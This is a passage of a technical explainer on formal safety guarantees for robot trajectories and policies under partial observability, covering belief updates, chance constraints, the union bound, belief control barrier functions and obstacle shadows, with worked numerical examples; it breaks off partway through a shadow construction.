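# Formal safety guarantees for robot trajectories and policies under partial observability and sensor noise

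## The problem: planning a safe path from noisy observations

A mobile robot, such as a self-driving car or a delivery drone, finds its way by motion planning. Its software takes an estimate of where things are and computes a path to the goal that avoids them. The estimate comes from sensors, which are imprecise and never cover everything. A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the chance of a collision stays below a stated limit, usually written ε. Some guarantees rule out collisions altogether, but they require stronger assumptions. "The chance of a collision" has several possible meanings. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) compared some of them in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* and found that a robot can satisfy certain reasonable-looking definitions of safety while taking actions already known to be unsafe.

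A wheeled robot, 60 cm wide, is crossing a storage hall with two crates ahead of it. The rear face of the nearer crate is about 3 m away, and the front face of the farther one is about 4 m away. The robot's goal is off to the left, so the short route runs crosswise through the gap between the crates. A longer route around them has plenty of room. The robot detects the crates only with a depth camera, which gives a distance for every pixel of its image. According to the readings, the gap is 1 m wide, which leaves 20 cm on either side of the robot.

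### What the camera gives and what it leaves out

The state is everything about the situation that matters for the task, which here means the robot's position and heading and the position and shape of each crate. An observation is the sensors' output, which depends on the state but is not enough to determine it. Roboticists call this partial observability.

Sensor noise is the best-measured part of the problem. Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, pointed four common depth cameras at a flat surface from distances between 60 cm and 4 m and compared the readings with a laser measurement. At 4 m, readings from the Intel RealSense D455 had a standard deviation of 3.05% of the distance, or about 12 cm, but their average was accurate to within about half a centimetre. At 2 m, readings from the smaller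 D435 scattered by only 1.5 cm, but their average was off by 1.87%, or almost 4 cm. Beyond a metre, the D435 tends to report objects as farther away than they are. A robot can average out scatter by taking more readings, but this does not reduce a constant bias.

The size of the noise also depends on the scene. *Noise in Structured-Light Stereo Depth Cameras* (2015) derives from how these cameras work that the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square of the distance. *What Can We Learn from Depth Camera Sensor Noise?* adds the optics and the object's colour, brightness and material as causes. In *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera*, Cai, Plozza and colleagues (2024) fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the errors of a small time-of-flight camera. The fit was very good along the line of sight but much worse across the image. Black and metallic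 surfaces produced so many invalid pixels that the noise there was hard to model.

The camera also has no readings for much of the scene. The near crate's rear face, which forms one side of the gap, is out of view, so the robot has to infer its position from the front face and a guess at the crate's depth. Anything on the floor behind the crate is hidden too. The far crate is beyond the 0.3 to 3 m range in which the D435 works best, and the camera's 87-degree-wide field of view leaves out most of the hall.

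### The belief, and one update in numbers

Since the robot cannot know the state, it keeps a probability distribution over possible states, given everything it has observed so far. This distribution is the belief. Each new observation changes it by Bayes' rule. In the notation of Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, if the belief is $b$, the robot takes action $a$ and then receives observation $o'$, the new belief in each state $s'$ is

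$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta(o' \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation would be in that state, and dividing by η makes the results add up to one.

Suppose the robot's software tracks only whether the gap is wide enough ("clear") or not ("blocked"). Before the robot looks, the software assigns "blocked" a probability of 20%. The crates do not move, so the prediction step leaves that probability unchanged. The detector, which is right 85% of the time in either case, then reports "clear".

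| | Blocked | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the report | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability of a "clear" report | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Belief after dividing by 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

A second "clear" report would lower the probability of "blocked" to 0.8%. If the first report had been "blocked", it would have raised that probability from 20% to 59%. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent. If the first report was wrong because the crate has a shiny side, the second will probably be wrong for the same reason, and the robot will become very confident in a false belief.

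Real planners usually work with a belief, meaning a probability distribution over positions, instead of a yes-or-no question. If the D455's error at 4 m is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 12 cm and no bias, and the robot has a single reading and no other information, there is about a 5% probability that the far crate's face is more than 20 cm nearer than the reading. Averaging two independent readings cuts the standard deviation to about 8.5 cm and that probability to about 1%. The probability never reaches zero, because a Gaussian gives every place in the hall some probability of containing the crate. *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) explains that planners using such beliefs therefore look for paths whose collision probability is below a threshold.

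The same arithmetic gives a badly wrong result with the D435. A hundred independent readings at 2 m would reduce the scatter from 1.5 cm to 1.5 mm. A robot that assumed unbiased noise would then be almost certain that it knew the crate's position to within half a centimetre, when its estimate was off by almost 4 cm.

### Trajectories and policies

The robot could cross the hall on a path fixed in advance, driving forward a set distance, turning left, and passing midway between the two faces. This is a trajectory, a path through time that later observations do not change. Axelrod and colleagues define it in the journal version of their paper as a map from time to robot configurations, where a configuration is a complete description of how the robot is placed. The robot could instead follow a fixed rule. For example, it might drive to within 2 m of the gap, look again, go through if the gap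 still measures at least a metre, and otherwise take the long way round. A rule like this, which picks what the robot does next from its observations so far, is a policy.

A trajectory suits what Axelrod and colleagues call the offline setting, where the robot has a fixed body of information and plans once. In the online setting observations keep arriving and the robot may change its plan, so the thing to certify is the policy. The distinction matters a great deal for safety. A trajectory has one collision probability given the information at hand. A policy leads to different paths on different days, depending on what the camera happens to report, and some of those paths may be much riskier than others. (Lauri and colleagues use the same two words for something else: in their survey an offline algorithm computes a policy for every possible belief before the robot sets off, while an online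 one works out each action as it goes.)

The standard model for choosing a policy is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations; the probability of each next state given the current state and action; the probability of each observation given the state; a starting belief; and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) still treats POMDPs as the standard model for decisions under uncertainty in robotics, although exact solutions are rarely feasible. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*,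 note that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a fixed number of steps, and undecidable in the worst case. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, credits sampling-based approximate solvers, developed since the early 2000s, with making POMDPs practical for many robots.

A POMDP has no safety limit built in. In the textbook example, which Lauri and colleagues use, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no idea and hears the same answer twice, there is a 3% chance that the tiger is behind the apparently good door, and opening that door has an expected reward of about 6.7. The model accounts for whether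 a 3% risk is acceptable only indirectly, through the size of the chosen penalty. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) argue in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* that solvers that maximise expected reward are awkward to use for robots whose failures are rare but catastrophic. Constrained versions of the model therefore add an explicit limit, either on an expected cost or on the probability of a violation.

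### Where the crate is, and where the robot is

A robot can hit a crate even if its planned path stays out of the region that the crate seems to occupy in the depth camera's data. Axelrod and colleagues explain that once the observation is made, the estimated region is fixed but the obstacle's true position is still random, so the obstacle may extend outside the estimate. If the robot's path grazes the estimated face of the far crate at 4.00 m, and the error is equally likely to go either way, the real face is in the robot's path half the time. With 20 cm of clearance, the probability falls to the 5% worked out above. The robot therefore needs a margin, and the proof must relate the size of that margin to a probability. Axelrod and colleagues do this with shadows, which are regions that contain the whole of the real obstacle with at least a chosen probability.

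The robot's own position is uncertain as well. Wheels slip, and a robot that steers for the middle of the gap may pass 10 cm to one side of it. Axelrod and colleagues observe that most earlier work concentrated on this robot-state uncertainty and took the obstacles as known, while they mainly study uncertain obstacles with the robot's state known. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, argue that a collision probability has to include both uncertainties, since a collision depends only on the relative position of the robot and the obstacle. If the errors are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add. With standard deviations of 12 cm for the crate's position and 5 cm for the robot's, the relative position has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12^2 + 5^2} = 13$ cm, and the risk at the far crate rises from 5% to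 about 6%.

The smaller error adds little to that sum, so a planner could reasonably ignore it. Adding the variances assumes that the two errors are independent. Many robots estimate their own position from landmarks, and Thomas and colleagues show that uncertainty about the landmarks causes errors in that estimate. If the crates are the landmarks, the two errors are correlated, and adding their variances can overestimate or underestimate the combined variance.

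### Adding up risks

The robot can hit either crate, so its total risk has to combine two probabilities. The tool that nearly every proof in this field uses is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. For any events $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_n)$$

Adding the probabilities double-counts every outcome in which two of the events happen, so the sum can be too large but never too small.

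If the risk of collision is 5% at each crate, the bound puts the total risk at no more than 10%. The true total depends on how the two collisions are related. If the only error is in the robot's sideways position, it can drift into one crate or the other but not both, and the total is exactly 10%. If the errors at the two crates are independent, the total is 9.75%. If both crates stood on the same side of the path, so that any drift that hit one would hit the other, the total would be 5%.

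The bound holds in all these cases, so a planner doesn't need to know which one applies. It requires neither mutually exclusive nor independent events, though the literature sometimes gets this wrong. Thomas and colleagues write that adding the risks along a path assumes mutually exclusive events, and Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020), in *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework*, treat conservative relaxations such as Boole's inequality as equivalent to assuming independence. Mutual exclusivity is only the case in which the bound is exact. Both papers fairly object that a planner relying on a loose bound will reject safe paths. Axelrod and colleagues prove that the bound is only slightly loose for rare, independent events. With ten crates that each carry a 0.1% risk, for example, it gives 1% when the true figure is 0.9955%. The bound can be very loose when events overlap strongly.

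The events can be time steps as well as crates, so a path of 50 steps with a 0.1% risk at each step has a total risk of at most 5%.

### What a limit of 1% leaves open

A guarantee that a robot's collision risk is at most 1% must specify whether the limit applies at each instant, over the whole drive through the gap, or over the robot's working life. Thomas and colleagues find the summed bound too conservative and recommend checking the limit separately at each configuration along the path. A limit at each configuration is a different guarantee from a limit on the whole path, rather than a tighter calculation of the same one. Vahs and colleagues move the other way, from guarantees at each moment to guarantees over a finite stretch of time.

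The meaning of a limit on average risk depends on what is averaged. Suppose a robot crosses a hall a thousand times, with clear camera readings on some days and poor ones on others. The limit could apply to all thousand crossings taken together, or to each day's crossing given what the camera reported that day.

The collision probability also depends on what information it is conditioned on. Halfway through, the robot has passed the near crate without touching it, so it has new information and a new collision probability for the rest of the path. Should the risk it has already taken still count against the 1%, or should the robot be allowed a new 1% each time it replans? Axelrod and colleagues propose two answers, which they call policy safety and absolute safety.

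The calculations behind the guarantee above require sensor noise that is Gaussian, unbiased and independent from one reading to the next. The D435 is biased even when new, and cameras also lose their calibration with use. Kraske and colleagues start from a policy already designed for one model of the sensor, and compute how far the real sensor may depart from that model before the policy's performance drops below a required level. They have to treat a sensor that is always wrong in the same way separately from one whose errors can change with everything the robot has done and observed so far.

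## Safety at each moment and safety over the whole trajectory

A risk limit for each instant of a drive and a risk limit for the whole drive are both chance constraints, which require the probability of a bad event to stay below a limit. For a drive of $N$ steps with state $x_t$ at step $t$, a per-step chance constraint with limit δ requires

$$P(x_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, N$$

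A joint chance constraint with limit Δ requires

$$P(x_t \text{ is unsafe for at least one } t) \le \Delta$$

A limit on the probability of collision over the whole trajectory also holds at each step, because a collision at any step is a collision on the trajectory. Meeting the same limit at each step does not guarantee it for the whole trajectory, where the probability of collision can be higher by an amount that depends on how the errors at different steps are related.

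### One minute at 0.1% per step

Suppose a robot's software checks for collisions ten times a second during a one-minute drive, and the risk at each of the 600 steps is exactly 0.1%. The risk over the minute could be any of these:

| Errors at different steps | Risk over the minute |
|---|---|
| No run ever has a collision at more than one step | 60% |
| Independent at every step | 45% |
| Constant for one second, then a fresh random value | 5.8% |
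| The same error throughout | 0.1% |

All four robots satisfy the same per-step limit of 0.1%. The 60% is the union bound, 600 × 0.1%. With independent errors the risk is $1 - 0.999^{600}$, and with errors that last a second it is $1 - 0.999^{60}$. In the last row, the robot misjudges the position of a wall once and keeps the wrong estimate.

Most real errors are in the middle of the table. A gust of wind lasts for many steps, and the constant bias of a D435 camera lasts for the whole drive. The union bound is usually much looser over time steps than over obstacles because neighbouring steps share nearly the same error, so the sum counts one collision many times. The bound also depends on how often the software checks. If errors last a second, the risk over the minute is 5.8% at both ten and twenty checks a second, but the union bound rises from 60% to a useless 120%.

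### Sharing out a joint limit

The union bound is loose, but it is still the usual way to enforce a joint limit. In this approach, called risk allocation, the planner gives each step its own limit $\delta_t$ so that the limits sum to at most Δ.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents the p-Sulu Planner, which limits the joint risk of failure over many steps. In its main example, a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The passengers accept a 1% risk of missing one of these goals, but only a 0.0001% risk of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. Each limit covers all the relevant steps together. Earlier planners divided such limits equally among the steps, which Ono and colleagues considered too conservative. The p-Sulu Planner chooses each step's share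 along with the path.

Suppose the robot in the storage hall takes a minute to cross, with a joint limit of 1%. Its measurements of the crates leave a standard deviation of 5 cm in its sideways position relative to each. It spends 20 of its 600 steps in the gap, with 20 cm of clearance on either side. Splitting the limit equally allows each step a 0.00167% risk, or half that for each crate while the robot is between them. If the errors are Gaussian, meeting the limit for each crate requires 4.3 standard deviations of clearance, or 21.5 cm, so the planner rejects the gap.

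If the planner instead reserves 0.9% for the gap and leaves 0.1% for the other 580 steps, each crate gets 0.0225% at each step in the gap. This requires a margin of only 17.5 cm, so the robot can go through. The steps in the open now need about 23 cm, but there is plenty of room there.

The equal split was very wasteful. At 20 cm of clearance, the risks in the gap add up to only 0.13%, and even this figure is probably too high. If the robot's error hardly changes during its two seconds between the crates, the true risk is close to that of a single step, about 0.006%. Flexible shares stop the planner from wasting risk on steps that don't need it, but they don't correct the double counting.

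A joint limit requires less extra clearance than one might expect, because Gaussian tails are thin. A limit of 1% at each step requires 2.3 standard deviations of clearance from a single wall. A limit of 1% over all 600 steps, split equally, requires 4.15. Making the limit per step 600 times stricter therefore less than doubles the clearance. However, the planner then relies on the Gaussian model for errors that occur once in 60,000 readings, and a model fitted to a few thousand readings has never been tested on errors that rare.

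The p-Sulu Planner also assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Its formula for how uncertainty grows holds only while the motors and control surfaces stay within their limits, so the planner reserves part of the allowed risk for the chance that they exceed them. It checks safety only at the time steps, so its guarantee doesn't cover collisions that happen between steps.

Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, closed that last hole for cars. Their planner uses precomputed regions that contain the car's whole body throughout each short time interval. It then computes an upper bound on the probability that an obstacle overlaps each region, and adds these up over all intervals and obstacles. The obstacle's position can have almost any smooth distribution, and every plan ends with the car braking to a stop. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 random scenarios on a three-lane highway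 ten times each, with a limit of 5% and a kilometre to drive:

| Planner | Finished | Crashed | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | 80.3% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| REFINE (avoids a box of five standard deviations) | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| CCPBA (looser bound on the risk) | 44.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| Cantelli MPC (checks separate instants only) | 25.6% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Cantelli MPC checked each instant separately, but it also lacked an emergency stop. When it found no safe plan, it kept its speed and sometimes ran into the car in front. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much checking separate instants contributed to the 74.4%.

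RADIUS crashed far less often than its 5% limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the approximations in their risk bound and to the oversized regions around the car. Adding up risks over intervals must also contribute, since much the same risk is counted several times when a car stays close to an obstacle for several intervals. In a separate test of left turns across traffic, the planner crashed in 4.4% of runs with the limit set at 50%. The limit applies to each plan separately, and a kilometre of highway takes many plans. The paper's theorem that the risk is at most ε "for all time" therefore holds for each plan but doesn't bound the total risk over many plans.

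### Keeping the belief inside a safe set

RADIUS needed about 0.4 seconds for each plan. A drone in gusty wind has to correct its motion much faster than that, and many designs therefore add a safety filter, a small program that checks every command just before the motors receive it. The usual tool is a barrier function $h$, which is non-negative wherever the robot is safe. For a drone at position $x$ flying towards a wall at 2 m, it could be $h(x) = 2 - x$, the distance left. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

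$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h$$

The drone may approach the wall at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away and at up to 10 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, so it slows down as it nears the wall and never reaches it.

This works if the drone knows $x$. Some versions allow for an estimation error with a known maximum, but a Gaussian error has no maximum. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) therefore defines the barrier function on the belief instead of the state.

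Their belief is Gaussian and comes from an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that approximates the robot's motion as linear around the current estimate. The belief consists of a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction. The safe region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, written $\alpha^T x \ge \beta$. A Gaussian in many dimensions is still Gaussian when measured along one direction, so the requirement that the robot be on the safe side with probability at least 1 − δ turns into a simple inequality:

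$$h_b(\mu, \Sigma) = \alpha^T\mu - \beta - z_\delta\sqrt{\alpha^T \Sigma\, \alpha} \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\alpha^T\mu - \beta$ is the expected clearance (if α has length one), the square root is the standard deviation towards the boundary, and $z_\delta$ is the number of standard deviations that the limit requires: 1.28 for a limit of 10% and 2.33 for 1%. The beliefs that satisfy the inequality form the safe set. In the paper's example, a drone may have at most a 10% probability of being beyond the wall. If its position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the mean must stay at least 12.8 cm away. (The example as printed has a plus sign in front of the last term, which would allow the mean to be beyond the wall. The general formula has the correct minus.)

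The filter treats $h_b$ as the barrier function. An ordinary controller proposes a command, and the filter finds the closest command for which $h_b$ does not fall too fast. Because $h_b$ depends on the covariance as well as the mean, the required clearance grows as uncertainty grows between measurements. If the drone's variance increases by 100 cm² every second, its standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20 cm in three seconds. A drone hovering 12.8 cm from the wall then has to back away to 25.6 cm, even though nothing has moved. Vahs, Pek and Tumova tested the filter on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, in artificial wind and under changing sensing conditions. They report that it was safer than filters that use only the state estimate, and that it ran at up to 1,000 commands a second.

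A chance constraint limits the probability that the drone is beyond the wall, but not how far beyond it the drone may be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for distance by averaging the outcome over the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. A CVaR constraint on clearance requires the average clearance in those cases to be non-negative. For a Gaussian belief and the 10% level, the factor of 1.28 becomes 1.75, so the drone has to stay 17.5 cm from the wall. Its probability of being beyond the wall is then about 4%.

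*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR in its belief barrier and describes the CVaR constraint as equivalent to the chance constraint. In fact, the CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint, but not the reverse. For example, a drone 15 cm from the wall satisfies the 10% chance constraint but violates the CVaR constraint. The paper's main contribution is to let sensor noise grow in proportion to the measured quantity, which is closer to how depth cameras behave than the constant noise assumed by the original filter. In simulations of a point moving on a line and a wheeled robot following a path, Walia and colleagues report that their filter was both safer and less cautious than the original.

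Other work does not assume that the belief is Gaussian. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) is one of several papers that represent the belief by particles, a large sample of possible states. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also allows the number of obstacles to be unknown. Its estimator tracks the expected number of objects in each region. If Λ is the expected number in the danger zone around the robot, and the objects are independent and follow a Poisson model, the probability that the zone is empty is $e^{-\Lambda}$. Limiting the probability that the zone contains an object to 5% therefore allows at most $\ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.051$ expected objects there. With 1,000 particles representing five expected objects, at most ten may be in the zone.

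Han and colleagues tested this in a tank on an underwater robot with a sonar. An operator ignored the obstacles while steering, and the filter changed the commands to keep the robot a safe distance from them. The obstacles were wooden laths and a second moving robot. Computing a command took less than 5 milliseconds on average. The method assumes the robot's own position is known.

### When a measurement arrives

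All these filters control how the belief changes between measurements. A new measurement changes it instantly, and no command can prevent that.

If the drone is exactly at its limit, 12.8 cm from the wall with a standard deviation of 10 cm, one reading from a sensor with the same standard deviation reduces the drone's uncertainty to 7.1 cm, so it needs only 9.1 cm of clearance. But the reading also shifts the mean by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm. There is a 30% probability that the mean shifts more than about 3.7 cm towards the wall, which puts the belief outside the safe set.

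Vahs and colleagues (2023) bound the probability that an update takes the belief out of the safe set, and propose keeping the belief some distance inside the set to reduce it. To lower the probability from 30% to 1%, the drone would have to stay about 25 cm from the wall, twice the original clearance. Walia and colleagues adapt the bound to their noise model, and Han and colleagues derive a condition under which an update keeps the belief safe.

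### Does a safe belief make a safe run?

If the filter works perfectly and the belief never leaves the safe set, the probability of being in an unsafe state at any given time is guaranteed to be at most δ. Vahs, Pek and Tumova state their problem in exactly these terms, and so do Han and colleagues. This guarantee is a per-step constraint with infinitely short steps.

The drone can meet this specification and still be almost certain to crash. Suppose it hovers 12.8 cm from the wall for a minute, measurements keep the standard deviation of its position error at 10 cm, and the error takes a new, independent random value every second. At each moment the probability of being beyond the wall is 10%, which the specification allows, but the probability of being beyond it at some point during the minute is $1 - 0.9^{60}$, or 99.8%. The union bound can't turn the limit at each moment into a useful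 limit for the whole flight, because continuous time has infinitely many instants to add up.

Vahs and colleagues distinguish between safety at each moment and safety over the whole trajectory in their 2026 paper. They warn that when risk is limited only at each instant, the probability of a safe run goes to zero as time passes. (They write "unsafe", but the argument requires "safe".) This happens when errors keep changing, whereas the risk from a single lasting error does not grow over time.

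Their solution is to give each particle a memory. The filter records the smallest clearance that each particle has had since the last measurement, and chooses commands that keep about 99% of the particles safe for the whole interval until the next one. If the particles are a fair sample of the belief, the true state also stays safe throughout the interval with a probability of at least 99%. For a run with $M$ measurements and a limit of $\bar\delta$ per interval, the paper gives

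$$P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge (1-\bar\delta)^M$$

A limit of δ for the whole run therefore requires a limit of $1-(1-\delta)^{1/M}$ for each interval. The formula printed in the paper, $1-\delta^{1/M}$, is wrong. For a 1% limit over 50 intervals, the correct value is 0.02% per interval. The printed formula gives 8.8%, which guarantees a 1% chance of a safe run instead of 99%.

The proof relies on some strong assumptions. One is that a measurement never moves a safe belief out of the safe set, an event that had a 30% probability in the example above. Vahs and colleagues report that they did not see this in their experiments. Another is that the particles and the true state are interchangeable draws from the belief, although the filter selects its commands to suit those particular particles. Multiplying the probabilities also requires that a robot which has been safe so far faces no more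 than the usual risk in the next interval. The union bound would avoid that last assumption but give a somewhat weaker guarantee. For 50 intervals with a 1% risk each, it guarantees a 50% probability of safety instead of 60.5%.

The experimental results were much better than the guarantee. In the "light-dark" task, a robot on a line starts from an unknown position, and its sensor works best right at the edge of the forbidden zone. In the "antenna" task, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna. Vahs and colleagues ran each task 100 times and compared their full system with reduced versions and with two tree-search solvers for constrained POMDPs. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and stayed safe throughout.

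| System | Light-dark: safe | Light-dark: success | Antenna: safe | Antenna: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Without the safety filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Without information gathering | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s planning step | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s planning step | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |

Removing the filter makes almost every light-dark run unsafe. The comparison with the tree-search solvers is harder to interpret, because those solvers limit an expected cost rather than the probability of a violation.

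The guaranteed figures are far lower. With a limit of 1% per interval and five measurements a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten seconds of the light-dark task is 60.5%. In a third task, where the robot finds its position by bumping into walls, the team had to raise the limit to 10% per interval because the robot would not move otherwise. Over the 50 intervals of a ten-second run, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is then 0.5%. The robot was actually safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The filter may well be good, but the theorem explains very little of its performance.

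Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, also track the worst moment of a run. Their controller looks 12 steps ahead, or 0.6 seconds, and finds the smallest safety margin along each predicted path. It then requires the CVaR of this margin, meaning its average over the worst 5% of cases, to be non-negative. This implies a joint guarantee that the whole 0.6 seconds are safe with a probability of at least 95%.

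The controller then plans again after every step. Enwerem and colleagues extend the guarantee over repeated plans with the union bound, which adds up the 5% chance of failure allowed for each plan. The total reaches 100% after 20 plans, or one second at 50 milliseconds per step, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Successive plans overlap almost completely, so the bound repeatedly counts the risk over nearly the same 0.6 seconds.

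In simulation, the controller had to make a robot arm slide a box into a slot with 8.75 mm to spare on each side, when the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 mm. At the 95% level, where it averaged over the worst 5% of cases, it succeeded in 82% of trials, against 55% when it averaged over the worst half. Each setting had 11 trials, so these rates correspond to nine and six successes. A baseline that used only the average estimate of the slot's position scored 50%, which is impossible with 11 trials. The controller represented the belief by 16 particles, so the worst 5% was a single particle. The paper acknowledges that this sampled version does not guarantee the constraint that the theorem assumes.

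### How the risk of leaving grows with time

A different approach is to calculate directly how likely random disturbances are to push the robot out of the safe set before a given time. *Safety Under Uncertainty* (2023) does this for a stochastic barrier function, one whose value changes partly at random. The starting point is the Wiener process $w(t)$, the continuous version of a random walk, whose variance grows in proportion to time. The paper takes a known result for the probability that this process stays below a level $a$ from the start until time $T$. In terms of the Gaussian distribution, it is

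$$P(\text{below } a \text{ until } T) = 1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(-z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian quantity falls more than $z$ standard deviations below its mean. The paper uses this to construct barrier functions that limit the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a fixed period.

For a drone that drifts with a standard deviation of 5 cm after one second, starting 15 cm from a wall with nothing to correct the drift, the formula gives:

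| Time | Safe at the final moment | Safe throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 seconds | 82.9% | 65.7% |
| 1 minute | 65.1% | 30.1% |
| 10 minutes | 54.9% | 9.7% |

In every row, the risk over the whole period is exactly twice the risk at the final moment. By symmetry, a drone that has reached the wall's position is equally likely to end up on either side, so half of the paths that cross are back on the safe side at the end. For this kind of error, a limit on the risk at each instant therefore limits the risk over the whole run to twice that amount. The union bound is much looser. If the risk at the end of a minute is 0.1%, the risk over the whole minute is 0.2%, but adding up the risks at 600 steps gives almost 9%.

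The hovering drone's error instead took a fresh value every second, so its chance of a safe run shrank by the same factor each second and was nearly zero after a minute. With uncorrected drift, the chance of a safe run eventually falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of its length, so a run four times as long is half as likely to be safe. The clearance needed to keep the risk fixed grows with the square root of the run's length. To keep the risk over the whole flight at 1%, the drifting drone needs about 1 m of clearance for a one-minute flight and more than 3 m for ten minutes.

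## Certifying a fixed trajectory with regions that contain the obstacles

Adding up risks over time steps double-counts most heavily when the crates stand still, because the robot's error about them never changes during the drive. For a fixed trajectory among obstacles that don't move, Axelrod and colleagues take time out of the calculation altogether. They work with the swept volume $V$, which is all the space that the robot's body passes through between start and goal. In their offline setting, a trajectory is ε-safe if

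$$P(V \text{ touches at least one obstacle}) \le \varepsilon$$

The trajectory determines $V$, and the probability comes from the belief about the obstacles. Because $V$ covers every instant, the limit applies to the whole drive, including between time steps.

This probability is usually hard to compute exactly, so Axelrod and colleagues bound it with shadows. An ε-shadow of an obstacle $O$ is any region $S$ with

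$$P(O \subseteq S) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

If $V$ stays out of $S$, the robot can hit the obstacle only when part of the obstacle lies outside $S$, which happens with probability at most ε. This bound does not depend on the length of the trajectory, so it still holds if the robot repeats the same path many times, provided that the obstacle does not move.

### Likely points and whole obstacles

A shadow has to contain the whole obstacle at once, so it differs from the simpler region made up of all the points that are individually likely to be inside the obstacle. Axelrod and colleagues show the difference with a coin flip. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a square crate stands on the left or on the right, and the two places don't overlap. Each place alone is a 0.5-shadow, because it contains the whole crate half the time. A robot that keeps out of one of them has at most a 50% chance of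 a collision.

Now look at single points. Every point in either place has a 50% probability of being inside the crate, and every other point has none. A planner that avoids only the points with a probability above 50% has nothing to avoid, and it may choose a path through both places, which is certain to hit the crate. With 100 possible places instead of two, no point would have a probability above 1%, and a path through all of them would still be certain to end in a collision. (If the planner also avoids points at exactly 50%, as in the paper's figure, it avoids both places and is perfectly safe. A threshold on single points can therefore go with any collision probability from zero to one.)

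This is the per-step limit again, but for points in space instead of moments in time. Axelrod and colleagues make this objection to probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), a formal language from Sadigh and Kapoor (2016) for specifying how a system must behave over time, such as staying clear of an obstacle with a given probability. They say PrSTL accounts only for how likely a point is to be inside an obstacle, so its guarantee is weaker than one based on shadows.

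### Building a shadow from a measured face

To compute shadows, Axelrod and colleagues model each obstacle as a polytope whose faces are uncertain. A polytope is a solid with flat faces, or a polygon in two dimensions. Software sorts the depth camera's points by face, then fits a plane to each group by Bayesian linear regression. If the prior is Gaussian and the noise is suitable, this gives a Gaussian distribution over the plane's coefficients. The result is a "polytope with Gaussian-distributed faces", or PGDF. The number of faces must be known in advance.

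In the plane, $x = (u, v, 1)$ represents the point $(u, v)$, and a vector α of three coefficients represents a face, with the obstacle on the side where $\alpha^T x \ge 0$. The 1 in $x$ lets $\alpha^T x$ include the face's offset. Multiplying α by a positive number leaves the face unchanged. When α is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the construction has four steps.

1. Take the ellipsoid of coefficient vectors around μ that has probability 1 − ε. It contains every α with $(\alpha-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\alpha-\mu) \le r^2$, where $r^2$ comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. For ε = 1% in the plane, $r$ is 3.37.
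2. Add all positive multiples of these vectors, since they describe the same faces. The ellipsoid becomes a cone with its tip at the origin.
3. Take the polar cone, which consists of every $x$ with $\alpha^T x \le 0$ for all α in the first cone. These points are clear of the obstacle for every face in the ellipsoid.
4. Return to physical space by keeping only the slice where the last coordinate of $x$ is 1.

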